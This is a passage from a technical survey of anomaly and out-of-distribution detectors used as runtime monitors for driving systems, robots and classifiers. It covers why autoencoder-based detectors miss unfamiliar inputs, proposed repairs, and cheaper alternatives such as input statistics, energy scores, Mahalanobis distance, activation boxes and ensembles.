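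*Dreaming the Unseen* (2026) applies the comparison to a robot's features over time. A model predicts the features of the next camera images, and the detector measures how far the observed features are from the prediction. In three tasks, it detected when somebody moved an object. The threshold was 0.0002 for stacking blocks, 0.0004 for pouring tea and 0.0012 for pressing a button, so a threshold that suits one task may be useless for another. An ordinary autoencoder's code is also a set of features, and Dario and colleagues mention monitors that look for outliers among the codes instead of measuring reconstruction error.

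### Single frames or windows

Some faults are invisible in a single frame. A frozen camera, for example, keeps sending a normal picture of the road, and the fault shows only across a sequence of frames, in which nothing moves. An autoencoder can detect this if its input is a window of several consecutive frames or sensor readings joined together. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Correia, Goos and colleagues, 2024) notes that anomalies lasting a single time step are rare in real machines, because a faulty machine seldom returns to normal before the next measurement.

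Windows also have drawbacks. A fault that has just begun occupies only a small part of the window, so it raises the score only slightly. If 4 of the 64 readings in a window have a squared error of 1 and the rest have no error, the score is only about 0.06. Long windows can also hide brief disturbances.

*Lightweight Multi-Scale Anomaly Detection for Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Wani and Sarangi, 2026) shows this with counts of taxi passengers in New York. A plain autoencoder reproduced the daily rise and fall but missed a small break in the rhythm. Wani and Sarangi then split each window of 64 readings into slow and fast components, gave each component its own small autoencoder, and added up the errors. The break now produced a sharp peak in the total error. The new detector caught every anomaly in both the taxi data and the temperature readings of an industrial machine. Its alarms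 were correct 91% of the time on the taxi data, but only 43% of the time on the machine data. Both results are probably optimistic, because Wani and Sarangi picked the threshold that worked best on the test data.

### Running cost

A plain autoencoder needs one pass through a network that can be very small. Wani and Sarangi's autoencoder has 97,000 parameters, takes 425 kilobytes, and ran on a circuit board that draws 5 to 10 watts. A diffusion score computed at a single noise level also needs only one pass, but each additional noise level or random draw adds another. Rebuilding the input over many small denoising steps takes even more computation.

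The difference in running time can determine whether a monitor is usable. *ReAP* (2026) compares the running times of several monitors for a robot whose control model takes 67 milliseconds to run. Diff-DAgger, which scores situations by denoising error, took 776 milliseconds, long enough for a car at 108 kilometres an hour to travel 23 metres.

### SelfOracle, an early driving monitor

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana, Weiss and Tonella, 2019) presents SelfOracle, a monitor that much of the later work on driving refers to. SelfOracle uses images from the front camera of a simulated car and is designed to predict crashes and departures from the road early enough to prevent them.

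The researchers used a simulator from Udacity, an online education company, with three tracks: one by a lake, one in a jungle and one in the mountains. They drove ten laps of each in normal conditions and used the images to train three existing steering networks. They trained the reconstruction models on images of the same normal driving.

For the test, each steering network drove two laps of each track in eight conditions, at up to 30 miles an hour, for a total of 72 simulations. One condition was normal, four added either a day-night cycle, rain, snow or fog, and three combined the day-night cycle with one kind of weather. The light and weather grew stronger and weaker over 60 seconds, so the cars met every part of a track in both mild and severe conditions.

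SelfOracle computes the mean squared pixel error of each reconstructed frame and averages it over several frames, so that one odd frame does not trigger an alarm. The researchers tried five reconstruction models. Four reconstruct single frames: a simple autoencoder with one hidden layer, a deeper one, a convolutional one (a type designed for images) and a variational one. The fifth predicts the current frame from the frames before it. They also tested their own version of DeepRoad, an earlier method that compares each image with a sample of training images.

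They cut the recordings into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. To count as a successful prediction, an alarm had to come in a window that ended 50 frames, more than four seconds, before the crash or departure. With thresholds intended to give a false alarm in 5% of normal windows, the results were:

| Method | Crashes and departures predicted | False alarms in changed conditions | False alarms in normal conditions |
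|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Simple autoencoder | 72% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Deep autoencoder | 56% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| Prediction from earlier frames | 10% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 4% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| DeepRoad | 33% | 9.7% | 5.4% |

The paper's introduction reports a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions alongside the 77%, but the detailed results give 4.6%. With three-second windows, that is roughly one false alarm per minute of ordinary driving. A stricter threshold cut the variational autoencoder's false-alarm rate to 0.2%, or about one alarm every 25 minutes, but also reduced the share of crashes and departures it predicted to 56%.

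In changed conditions, only 28% of the variational autoencoder's alarms at the first threshold came before a crash or departure. Many of the others probably came from rain or darkness that the steering network could handle. They count as false alarms because the study tested whether the monitor predicted the car's failures, not whether it detected unfamiliar images.

The most elaborate models did not have a clear advantage. The simple autoencoder did nearly as well as the variational one, and the researchers recommend it for its efficiency. The model that predicts from earlier frames ranked dangerous windows above safe ones about as well as the variational autoencoder, with an AUROC of 0.92, but it caught only 10% of the failures because its threshold was far too high.

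SelfOracle's best-known claim is that it predicts failures up to six seconds ahead. The claim comes from a separate analysis, in which the researchers lengthened the gap between the alarm and the failure to 60 frames and found that performance fell only slightly. They advise caution because the simulated weather was designed to worsen smoothly, which gave an unusually long warning; a sudden hazard would give much less.

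Even four seconds would be enough for a car going 30 miles an hour to brake gently to a stop, but not for a driver who needs five seconds to take over. The study did not test any fallback, because the monitors ran on images recorded during earlier drives.

The main criticism of SelfOracle, according to *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), is that it uses no information from inside the steering network. The monitor and the network share only their training images.

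### Recent tests on cars and robots

Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, fitted a monitor of this type to a real car, a Volkswagen ID.3. The monitor draws on autoencoders and on GANomaly, a related method that trains the copying network against a second network. In a car park, an actor lay down in the car's path. The training data included pedestrians, but none lying on the ground. The monitor flagged the actor as an anomaly and triggered an emergency stop.

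The researchers then retrained the system on the recorded scene and repeated the test. The perception model now recognised the person on the ground as a pedestrian, and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. From then on, stopping for someone in that position depended on the perception model and the rest of the driving system.

The test shows that the chain from camera to brakes can work, but a staged scene doesn't provide a detection or false-alarm rate. Aslam and colleagues also designed, but have not yet tested, a fallback that would switch the car to a simpler system that finds obstacles by applying fixed rules to laser measurements.

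When a robot plans its movements with a diffusion model, that model can also serve as the detector. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) tests two versions. One adds noise to the robot's planned movements and rebuilds them over many denoising steps. The other measures only the denoising error, which takes less computation because it skips the rebuilding. The denoising score was the next best alternative to STAC, a monitor that checks whether a robot's successive plans agree with each other. But both scores became much worse at predicting failure when the robot could still complete its task after a small change in its surroundings.

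## Why reconstruction-based detectors miss unfamiliar inputs

A detector based on reconstruction error works only if the model reconstructs unfamiliar inputs worse than normal ones. Training lowers the error on normal data, but nothing in an ordinary autoencoder's loss keeps the error high on other inputs. If the model reconstructs an unfamiliar input well, the monitor raises no alarm.

### Zero error at any distance

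Roel Bouman and Tom Heskes study this weakness in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*. They begin with a linear autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder only multiply numbers by fixed weights and add them up. Once fully trained, it keeps the $d$ directions along which the normal data vary most and discards the rest. Let these directions be the columns of a matrix $V$, each of length one and at right angles to the others, so that $V^\top V = I$. For data with a mean of zero, the code is $z = V^\top x$ and the copy is

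$$\hat{x} = Vz = VV^\top x$$

Now take a point $a = Vc$, where $c$ is any list of $d$ numbers. Its copy is

$$VV^\top a = V(V^\top V)c = Vc = a$$

The error is zero no matter how large $c$ is, so a point can move arbitrarily far from the data along a retained direction without raising its anomaly score.

This is why the wheel-speed autoencoder could copy readings of 200 and 200 perfectly. A similar example compares a distant point with one close to the data. Suppose normal readings lie near the diagonal, between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the autoencoder keeps one direction, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. (The mean of the data is on the diagonal too, so subtracting it first would not change the copies.)

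- The point (100, 100) has the code $200/\sqrt{2} \approx 141.4$. The decoder turns this back into (100, 100), so the score is 0.
- The point (0.6, 0.4) has the code $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. The decoder turns this into (0.5, 0.5), so the score is $(0.1^2 + 0.1^2)/2 = 0.01$.

The distant point gets the lower score because the autoencoder's score is the distance to an infinite line, while the normal data occupy only a short piece of that line. No threshold can correct this, because a threshold low enough to flag a score of zero would flag every input.

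### Experiments with non-linear autoencoders

Practical autoencoders are non-linear, but many use ReLU units, which compute $\max(0, u)$, leaving positive numbers unchanged and turning negative ones into zero. Far enough from the data, moving further out no longer switches any unit on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one. Bouman and Heskes prove that a ReLU autoencoder can fail in this way on data along a diagonal, but they rely on experiments for more complicated data.

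In one set of experiments, researchers trained small autoencoders on two-dimensional data that formed one cluster, two clusters or a curve. With ReLU units, the networks reconstructed some points well outside the data almost perfectly, in places better than much of the normal data. One network also reconstructed points in the gap between two clusters. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, largely prevented this problem far from the data but still left a band of low reconstruction error between the clusters.

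For images, Bouman and Heskes used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained an autoencoder with a code of only two numbers on the digits 4, 5 and 7, then searched for codes that decoded to images the network could copy well. One such image resembled none of the three digits, yet its error was 0.014, compared with at least 8.47 for every training image. A network trained on 0 and 1 also copied a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with a training minimum of 1.61.

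The blind spots appeared in only some networks, depending on the choice of digits and the random starting weights. Some vanished after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. One suspicious region contained slanted 1s, which a user would probably want the detector to accept. The decoder also generated the test images, which makes them easier to reconstruct than most unfamiliar images. The experiment shows that blind spots exist, but it doesn't measure how often a camera's images would fall in one.

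### Failures on images nobody designed to fool the detector

Ordinary test images from unfamiliar classes can also get reconstruction errors that are too low. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018), Denouden, Salay and colleagues trained an autoencoder only on zeros and found other digits that it reconstructed better than about half of the unseen zeros. In *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (2021), Yoon, Noh and Park left out one digit at a time during training and measured how well the error identified the missing digit. The AUROC averaged 0.68. For the digit 1 it was 0.13, so a random 1 usually had a lower error than a random digit from the training classes.

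Blur is more worrying for a camera monitor. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, trained several autoencoders on sharp, high-quality photographs. Their variational autoencoder's mean squared error was roughly nine times lower on strongly blurred photographs than on sharp ones, because it had learned to reproduce smooth areas but not fine detail, and blurred photographs contain little fine detail. Its AUROC averaged 0.13 over seven blur tests. A plain autoencoder did better on blur, at 0.57, but scored 0.44 on rain and 0.30 on underwater images.

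SelfOracle's variational autoencoder predicted most of the crashes in simulated bad weather, so reconstruction-based detection can work on degraded images. But this is weak evidence that it would detect a smeared lens on another camera.

An autoencoder can get worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as it gets better at reconstructing normal ones. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025), the CMS Collaboration, which runs one of the large detectors at CERN, trained an autoencoder on simulated sprays of particles from top quarks and tested it on sprays that might reveal dark matter. The AUROC rose early in training, then dropped to about 0.5, no better than guessing, while the error on normal data kept improving. An engineer with only normal data would have seen the error improve but not the drop in AUROC.

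### Competing explanations

Some researchers blame an identity shortcut, in which the network learns to pass any input through unchanged. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, reply that a small enough bottleneck makes this impossible. They consider the layer of $D$ numbers just before the code, and the linear steps that compress it to $d$ numbers and expand it again. To pass everything through, the two weight matrices would have to satisfy

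$$W_1 W_2 = I_{D \times D}$$

Requiring the product of the two matrices to equal the identity gives $D^2$ equations in $2Dd$ unknown weights, and Cai and colleagues conclude that there is no solution if $d < D/2$. In fact, there is no solution for any $d < D$, because the product has rank at most $d$ and the identity has rank $D$.

Preventing the shortcut does not solve the problem. The autoencoder in the diagonal example changes (0.6, 0.4), so it does not copy everything, but it still copies (100, 100). The digit autoencoder could not copy everything either, since it compressed each image to two numbers. When CMS shortened the code for its eight-number inputs from six numbers to two, the AUROC stayed near 0.5. Cai and colleagues themselves found that networks with short codes reproduced parts of the abnormal regions in medical images.

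A shorter code still often helps. On one set of chest X-rays, cutting the code from 128 numbers to 4 raised the AUROC from 0.61 to 0.73. On brain scans, the best length was 32, and cutting the code to 4 lowered the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.71. Cai and colleagues explain the difference with information theory. Ideally, the code holds all the information needed to describe normal images and has no room for anything else, so more varied normal images need a longer code. But *MedIAnomaly* (2024) points out that researchers still have to find the best length from test results.

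Interpolation between clusters better explains several of the failures. A network that can reconstruct two kinds of normal input can often reconstruct mixtures of them too. Yoon and colleagues note that a 4 laid over a 7 looks somewhat like a 9, and their plain autoencoder had an AUROC of only 0.54 when 9 was the digit left out of training. In the diagonal example, the network instead extrapolates beyond a single cluster.

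Another explanation is that unfamiliar images share low-level features with normal ones. Edges and smooth patches occur in nearly all photographs, so a network that has learned to reconstruct them can reconstruct much of an image even if its subject did not appear in the training data. This fits the results on blur, and it would also explain why autoencoders tend to miss anomalies that are simpler than the training data.

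These explanations are compatible, and which ones apply probably depends on the data. The identity shortcut has the least support as a general explanation, because many failures persist even with short codes.

### When unfamiliar images are more likely than normal ones

Detectors that use a generative model's probability density instead of reconstruction error, raising an alarm when an input's density is low, can also miss unfamiliar inputs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a model that computes its density exactly, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow generally assigned higher density to photographs of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

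They reported the results in bits per dimension. For an image of $D$ numbers this is

$$\text{BPD}(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}$$

so a lower figure means a higher density. Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Each image contains 3,072 numbers, so the gap of 1.075 bits adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model gave a typical house number a density some $2^{3300}$ times higher than a typical photograph of the kind it had trained on.

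Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with clothing and handwritten digits, with faces and house numbers, and in two other types of generative model, including variational autoencoders. It was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference. Images of a single colour got the highest density. The effect runs in only one direction, however, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

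Their explanation is that house numbers "sit inside" the photographs: the pixel values have roughly the same average but vary less. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose the model's density is a bell curve in $D$ dimensions, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ in each, and it fits the normal data exactly. If unfamiliar data have the same mean but a smaller variance $s^2$, their average log density is higher by

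$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{unfamiliar}}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}[\log p(x)] = \frac{D(\sigma^2 - s^2)}{2\sigma^2}$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $s^2 = 0.8$ and $D = 3{,}072$, the difference is about 307. Unfamiliar images are closer to the peak of the density curve. Almost no normal images are there, because the region around the peak is tiny compared with the space further out. Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar formula for a restricted version of Glow, using an approximation. They also confirmed one of its predictions, that making images greyer raises their likelihood.

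One response is to flag inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as those whose likelihood is too low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) applies this test to small batches of images. The test fails when normal and unfamiliar images have about the same likelihood, as happened with a Glow model trained on faces and tested on CIFAR-10. A monitor that tests batches also has to collect several inputs before it can give a result.

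### Adding a distance between codes

One fix for extrapolation that takes little compute is to check whether the input's code is unusual. Denouden and colleagues add the reconstruction error to the Mahalanobis distance between the input's code and the average training code. This distance is measured relative to how much the training codes vary. If the normal points in the diagonal example are spread evenly, the code of (100, 100) is about 345 standard deviations from the average, so the combined score is very large.

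In tests on digits, the combined score raised the AUROC for eight of the ten normal classes. The AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.91 when 3 was the normal digit, but fell from 0.92 to 0.80 when 5 was. The combined score takes little extra computation, but the engineer has to choose how to weight its parts.

Gaps between clusters remain a problem. Suppose half the normal data lie near (0, 0) and half near (1, 1). The average code then corresponds to (0.5, 0.5), where there are no data, yet an input at that point has zero reconstruction error and zero distance from the average code. Comparing each input's code with the nearest training codes would detect inputs in the gap, but this requires searching the training set for every input, which Denouden and colleagues consider impractical for many applications. An anomaly can also have the same code as a normal input, in which case no distance between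 codes can separate them.

### Memory modules

The detector in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (2019) reconstructs each input from stored codes typical of normal data, instead of from the input's own code. It learns these codes during training. At runtime, it finds the stored codes most similar to the input's code and gives the decoder a combination of them. The reconstruction of an unfamiliar input should then look like normal data, which produces a large error.

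Normal inputs also have to pass through the memory, and unusual but harmless ones may be reconstructed poorly, which would cause more false alarms. The memory also makes the network harder to train. Cai and colleagues compared a network with a memory to a plain autoencoder with the same code length. The memory network did slightly better on two sets of chest X-rays and worse on two sets of brain scans. On one set of brain scans, the AUROC was 0.64 with the memory and 0.83 without. A plain autoencoder with the best code length, chosen from test results, beat the memory network on all four sets.

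### Normalised autoencoders

The normalised autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues changes the training objective so that low error in one place has to come at the expense of low error elsewhere. It turns the reconstruction error $s(x)$ into a probability density:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-s(x)/T}}{\Omega}, \qquad \Omega = \int e^{-s(x)/T}\,dx$$

Here $T$ is a constant and $\Omega$ makes the total probability equal to one. An autoencoder with zero error along an endless line would make $\Omega$ infinite, so this definition rules out the failure in the diagonal example.

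Training maximises the density of the normal data. Nobody can compute $\Omega$ directly for images, so each training step uses samples instead:

1. Take a batch of normal inputs.
2. Generate a batch of samples from the model's own density, by moving points step by step towards lower reconstruction error while adding some random noise.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the error on the normal inputs and raise it on the samples.

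If the network copies some unfamiliar images well, those images have a high density. Sampling should therefore find them, and the next adjustment raises their error. Once the samples have the same distribution as the normal data, the two adjustments cancel out on average.

The improvement was large. Yoon and colleagues trained several models on CIFAR-10 photographs and got these AUROCs from reconstruction error:

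| Unfamiliar images | Plain autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | Normalised autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.175 | 0.191 | 0.920 |
| Uniform grey | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.963 |
| Clothing | 0.650 | 0.700 | 0.819 |
| Faces | 0.655 | 0.662 | 0.887 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The grey images matter for a monitor that should detect fog, because very dense fog makes camera images look similar. All three detectors are perfect on random noise (last row), including the two that are nearly always wrong about plain grey, so passing an easy test does not show that a detector will catch other unfamiliar inputs.

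Sampling adds many steps to each round of training a normalised autoencoder, and it has to be done well. In the test with one digit missing, a plain autoencoder averaged 0.677. Normalised autoencoders with two standard sampling methods did barely better, at 0.679 and 0.682, while one whose sampling starts from images the decoder can produce averaged 0.955. Yoon and colleagues also had to train the network as an ordinary autoencoder first, and they used a separate set of unfamiliar images to choose its settings.

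### The Wasserstein version

When CMS tried a normalised autoencoder on its particle data, training became unstable. The loss is the average error on normal data minus the average error on the samples, so the network can keep lowering it by increasing the error on the samples. CMS changed the loss to prevent this, and detection improved for thousands of passes through the data before deteriorating. The region of low error had spread beyond the normal data, but the two average errors were still equal, so the loss did not show the deterioration.

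In October 2025, CMS proposed a loss that does respond to this spread, the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance the samples would have to move to match the normal data. It rose when detection began to deteriorate, and CMS could compute it without any examples of anomalies. Training the network to minimise it directly was stable, and the distance was lowest at about the point where detection was best. The resulting detector matched or beat the earlier normalised versions without a bottleneck.

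Computing the distance takes about 90% of the time for each training batch and can make training up to ten times slower. At runtime, the detector needs no more computation than an ordinary autoencoder. The method is hard to scale to data with many dimensions because, with $n$ samples in $d$ dimensions, the error in estimating the distance can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/d}$. At that rate, halving the error takes $2^d$ times as many samples, which is 256 times as many for the eight measurements that CMS used and impractically many for an image. CMS suggests an approximation based on one-dimensional projections but did not test it. The method can also fail if the training data contain anomalies or the sampling misses a region that the network reconstructs well.

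### Ranges that are too broad or too narrow

In September 2026, Yamaç and colleagues linked several of these failures to an autoencoder's range, the set of all outputs it can produce. The network copies anomalies if its range is too broad, but a range that is too narrow makes it copy some normal inputs badly, which causes false alarms.

Suppose a machine has three sensors. In normal operation the first sensor's value always varies, and either the second's or the third's varies with it, but never both. A linear autoencoder that copies both kinds of normal reading has to keep all three directions, so it also copies the abnormal reading (1, 1, 1) perfectly. Yamaç and colleagues call this "join blindness". If the code holds only one number, the network keeps the first sensor's value, which varies most often. It then copies the normal reading (1, 1, 0) as (1, 0, 0), with a score of 1/3. They call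 this tendency to keep only what the normal groups share "meet preference".

An autoencoder's range is the set of outputs it can produce. Among ranges that include every normal input, the one containing nothing else provably keeps anomalies as far away as possible. A linear network usually cannot have this range. In a small simulation with two groups of normal data, a linear autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.46 and a non-linear one had 1.00. The proof concerns the distance from an input to the nearest point in the range, but a real autoencoder may not output that point.

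Their proposed repair, push–pull training, adds a disturbance such as blur or noise to a normal input $x$, which gives $\tilde{x}$. The network's output $\hat{x}$ for the disturbed input then has to be close to the original and far from the disturbed version:

$$L = \|\hat{x} - x\| + \max\big(0,\; \alpha\|\tilde{x} - x\| - \|\hat{x} - \tilde{x}\|\big)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the minimum distance required. A second autoencoder then trains in the same way on the codes of the first.

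Yamaç and colleagues repeated the experiment with the digits 4, 5 and 7, using the other digits as anomalies. The original autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.866. Lengthening the code from two numbers to nine raised it to 0.893, and push–pull training added only another 0.004. The full set of changes brought it to 0.929.

The gains on damaged photographs were much larger. Across 16 tests with noise, blur, rain and underwater images, the average AUROC was 0.50 for a plain autoencoder, 0.93 with push–pull training and 0.94 with the second autoencoder, which doubles the size of the network. Training included artificial blur and noise but no rain or underwater scenes, so the method can generalise to disturbances it was not trained on.

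How far the method generalises is uncertain, because its guarantee covers only cases close to the disturbances used in training. *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) similarly argues that detectors trained on artificial anomalies work well only if those anomalies resemble real ones. New kinds of object are still hard to detect. With one CIFAR-10 class as normal and the other nine as anomalies, the full method averaged an AUROC of 0.72, only slightly above the best earlier method's 0.70. Those tests also used some anomalies to decide which version of the network to keep.

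### Searching for blind spots

Since none of these repairs is complete, Bouman and Heskes recommend looking for blind spots before relying on an autoencoder. If the code has only two numbers, an engineer can decode a grid of codes and inspect any images that have a low error but look wrong. For longer codes, they suggest searching for such images with an optimisation algorithm. Finding one proves that the detector has a blind spot, but a search that finds none may have missed it. Blind spots can also appear or disappear with further training, so the engineer has to repeat the search for every new version of the detector.

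## Other kinds of detector and how to choose among them

A reconstruction-based detector needs its own network, and no search can prove that it catches every unfamiliar input. Other detectors use numbers that the monitored model already computes, or a few measurements of the input. These detectors also miss some unfamiliar inputs, though often different ones. The choice therefore depends on which unfamiliar inputs matter and how much of the model the builder can read.

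### Simple input statistics

The cheapest detectors measure a few properties of an image and check whether each is in its usual range. One such property is average brightness. Another is entropy, which measures how varied the pixels are. If a share $p_k$ of the pixels has brightness level $k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

A uniform grey image has an entropy of 0, and an image that uses 256 grey levels equally often has an entropy of 8 bits. A third measure, the quantity of edges, can be as simple as the average difference between neighbouring pixels. Thick fog usually lowers both entropy and the quantity of edges.

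Engineers compute each statistic for the normal images and set its limits to exclude a small share at each end. With 10,000 normal images and limits at the 0.5% and 99.5% quantiles, 50 images fall below the lower limit and 50 above the upper one. Four statistics that each reject 1% of normal images will together reject between 1% and 4%, depending on how much the sets of rejected images overlap.

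Quantiles have the advantage of not assuming a bell curve. A limit of three standard deviations covers 99.7% of a bell curve, but Cheng and colleagues warn against assuming that shape without reason. They suggest Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution but guarantees only that 89% of cases are within three standard deviations.

Checks on input statistics need only unlabelled normal images, with no access to the model, and they take far less time than running a network. They fail when an unfamiliar image has ordinary light and texture. A cow on a sunny road barely changes the average brightness, so these checks are better at finding camera and lighting problems than at finding new objects.

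### Confidence and energy

A classifier's own probabilities give an anomaly score without any fitting:

$$s(x) = 1 - \max_i \sigma(z)_i$$

Here $\sigma(z)_i$ is the softmax probability of class $i$. The entropy of these probabilities is a similar score that takes every class into account. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both give a confidence of 0.5, but their entropies are 1 bit and 1.5 bits.

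The main weakness is that the classifier can be confident when it shouldn't be. One remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant $T$ greater than 1 before applying the softmax function. This spreads out probabilities that would otherwise bunch near 1. When Cheng and colleagues used $T = 3$ on their digit classifier, a confidence cutoff of 0.6 rejected a large share of the clothing pictures, and the classifier still worked well on digits.

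Temperature scaling still ignores the overall level of the raw scores. With $T = 3$, scores of 8, 2 and 1 give the top class a probability of 0.81, and so do scores of −2, −8 and −9. Energy does take the level into account:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The first set of scores has an energy of −8.0 and the second an energy of 2.0. Higher energy suggests a less familiar input, so the energy can serve directly as the anomaly score.

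Confidence and energy take almost no time to compute because they use outputs the model has already produced. Confidence needs only the output probabilities, while energy needs the raw scores, which a remote service may not provide. Energy also depends on the overall level of the raw scores. The usual training loss for classifiers depends only on the differences between them, so training does not directly make their overall level a good guide to whether an input is familiar.

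### Mahalanobis distance

Other detectors look at the model's internal activations. The simplest version takes one activation at a time and counts how many standard deviations it is from its average. This misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. The Mahalanobis distance catches them by taking into account how the activations vary together:

$$s(x) = \sqrt{(h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}$$

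Here $h$ is the list of activations for the input $x$, $\mu$ is their average over the normal data, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each activation varies and how each pair vary together.

Suppose there are two activations, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

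and multiplying out gives

$$s(x)^2 = \frac{h_1^2 + h_2^2 - 1.6\,h_1 h_2}{0.36}$$

- For activations of (2, 2), this is $(4 + 4 - 6.4)/0.36 = 4.4$, so the score is 2.1.
- For activations of (2, −2), it is $(4 + 4 + 6.4)/0.36 = 40$, so the score is 6.3.

Each of these activations is two standard deviations from its mean, and the two points are equally far from the centre in the ordinary sense. The second gets three times the score because its activations move in opposite directions.

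For a classifier, the usual method computes a separate mean for each class and one covariance matrix for all of them, then scores each input by its distance to the nearest class mean. Fitting it requires labelled data and access to the activations. With 2,000 activations, the matrix has four million entries, so estimating it also requires many examples. With too few examples, the matrix may have no inverse, so engineers add a small constant to its diagonal.

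The method assumes that each class forms an ellipse-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the activations of deep networks may not fit this assumption. A variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, also computes the distance from the mean of all the training data, ignoring classes, and subtracts its square from the square of the original distance. This removes unusual variation that doesn't help tell the classes apart.

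### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of the normal data. It stores the activations for the training images and scores a new input by its distance to the $k$-th closest of them. If the normal data form tight clusters near (0, 0) and (1, 1), the detector can flag an input at (0.5, 0.5), which a detector that measures distance from the overall average would miss.

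Many versions first rescale each list of activations to length one, which tends to improve results on images but discards how strong the activations are. Rescaling would move (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1) to the same point, so the input in the gap would look familiar again.

Storage is a bigger problem. A million training images with 2,000 activations each take up 8 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and the monitor has to search them for every input. Using a smaller sample or an approximate search reduces this burden. Odd or mislabelled training examples can also make unusual inputs near them look normal, especially when $k$ is small.

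### Boxes around activations

Box abstraction, the method behind Outside-the-Box, stores only the lowest and highest value that each activation takes on normal inputs, and it checks a new input by comparing each activation with those two values. Nearest-neighbour detectors need more storage as the training set grows, but box abstraction needs more only if engineers add more boxes.

A single box often contains a lot of empty space. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) illustrates this with five points in two groups. Three points have a first coordinate of at most 0.2 and a second of at least 0.5. The other two have a first coordinate of at least 0.6 and a second of at most 0.3. One box around all five runs from 0.1 to 1.0 in the first coordinate and from 0.2 to 1.0 in the second, so it includes (0.9, 0.9), although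 no point is near there. If engineers first split the points into two clusters and give each its own box, (0.9, 0.9) is outside both. When the original box is divided into 25 equal cells, the two smaller boxes touch only 7 of them.

Wu and colleagues also build boxes from inputs that the model got wrong. Their monitor accepts an input that falls only in boxes for correct answers, marks it as uncertain if it falls in both kinds of box, and otherwise rejects it. If the two kinds overlap even when the boxes are small, the model's activations at the monitored layer do not separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and a builder should probably monitor another layer.

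The original box monitors gave only a yes or no. Yahiaoui and colleagues instead compute a score, either by counting the activations that fall outside the nearest box or by adding up how far outside they are. For (0.9, 0.9), the count is 1 and the total distance is 0.6. When the model is unsure of the class, they compute a score for each possible class and average the scores, weighted by the model's probabilities. On one set of small photographs, running the classifier over the test images took 4 seconds, and scoring them added 0.8 seconds.

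An object detector needs a different version, because one picture may contain many objects from different classes. In *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues ignore the classes and compute a single range for each activation, about two standard deviations either side of its mean. The score is the share of activations that fall outside their ranges. They fitted the monitor to 500 street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset and kept another 100 for comparison.

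The researchers then tested 100 photographs from a different collection, also taken from a car in a German city. Every one scored higher than all 100 comparison images. That is a good result if the aim is to recognise the training distribution, but it would mean many false alarms if the object detector works well on the second collection.

### Ensemble disagreement

An ensemble is a group of models that learn the same task from different samples of the data or different random starting weights. On familiar inputs they should mostly agree, because the data tell them all the same thing. If model $m$ gives the output $\hat{y}^{(m)}$ and the average of the $M$ outputs is $\bar{y}$, the score is

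$$s(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \|\hat{y}^{(m)} - \bar{y}\|^2$$

Suppose three models estimate the distance to the car ahead. Estimates of 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 metres give a score of 0.03, and estimates of 6, 10 and 14 metres give 10.7.

An ensemble needs no access to internal activations, but it requires training several models and running all of them on every input. Five models of equal size take about five times the computation of one. The models can also make the same mistake. If none of them was trained on foggy scenes, they may all wrongly classify a foggy road as empty, and the disagreement score will be close to zero.

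### Comparisons on images

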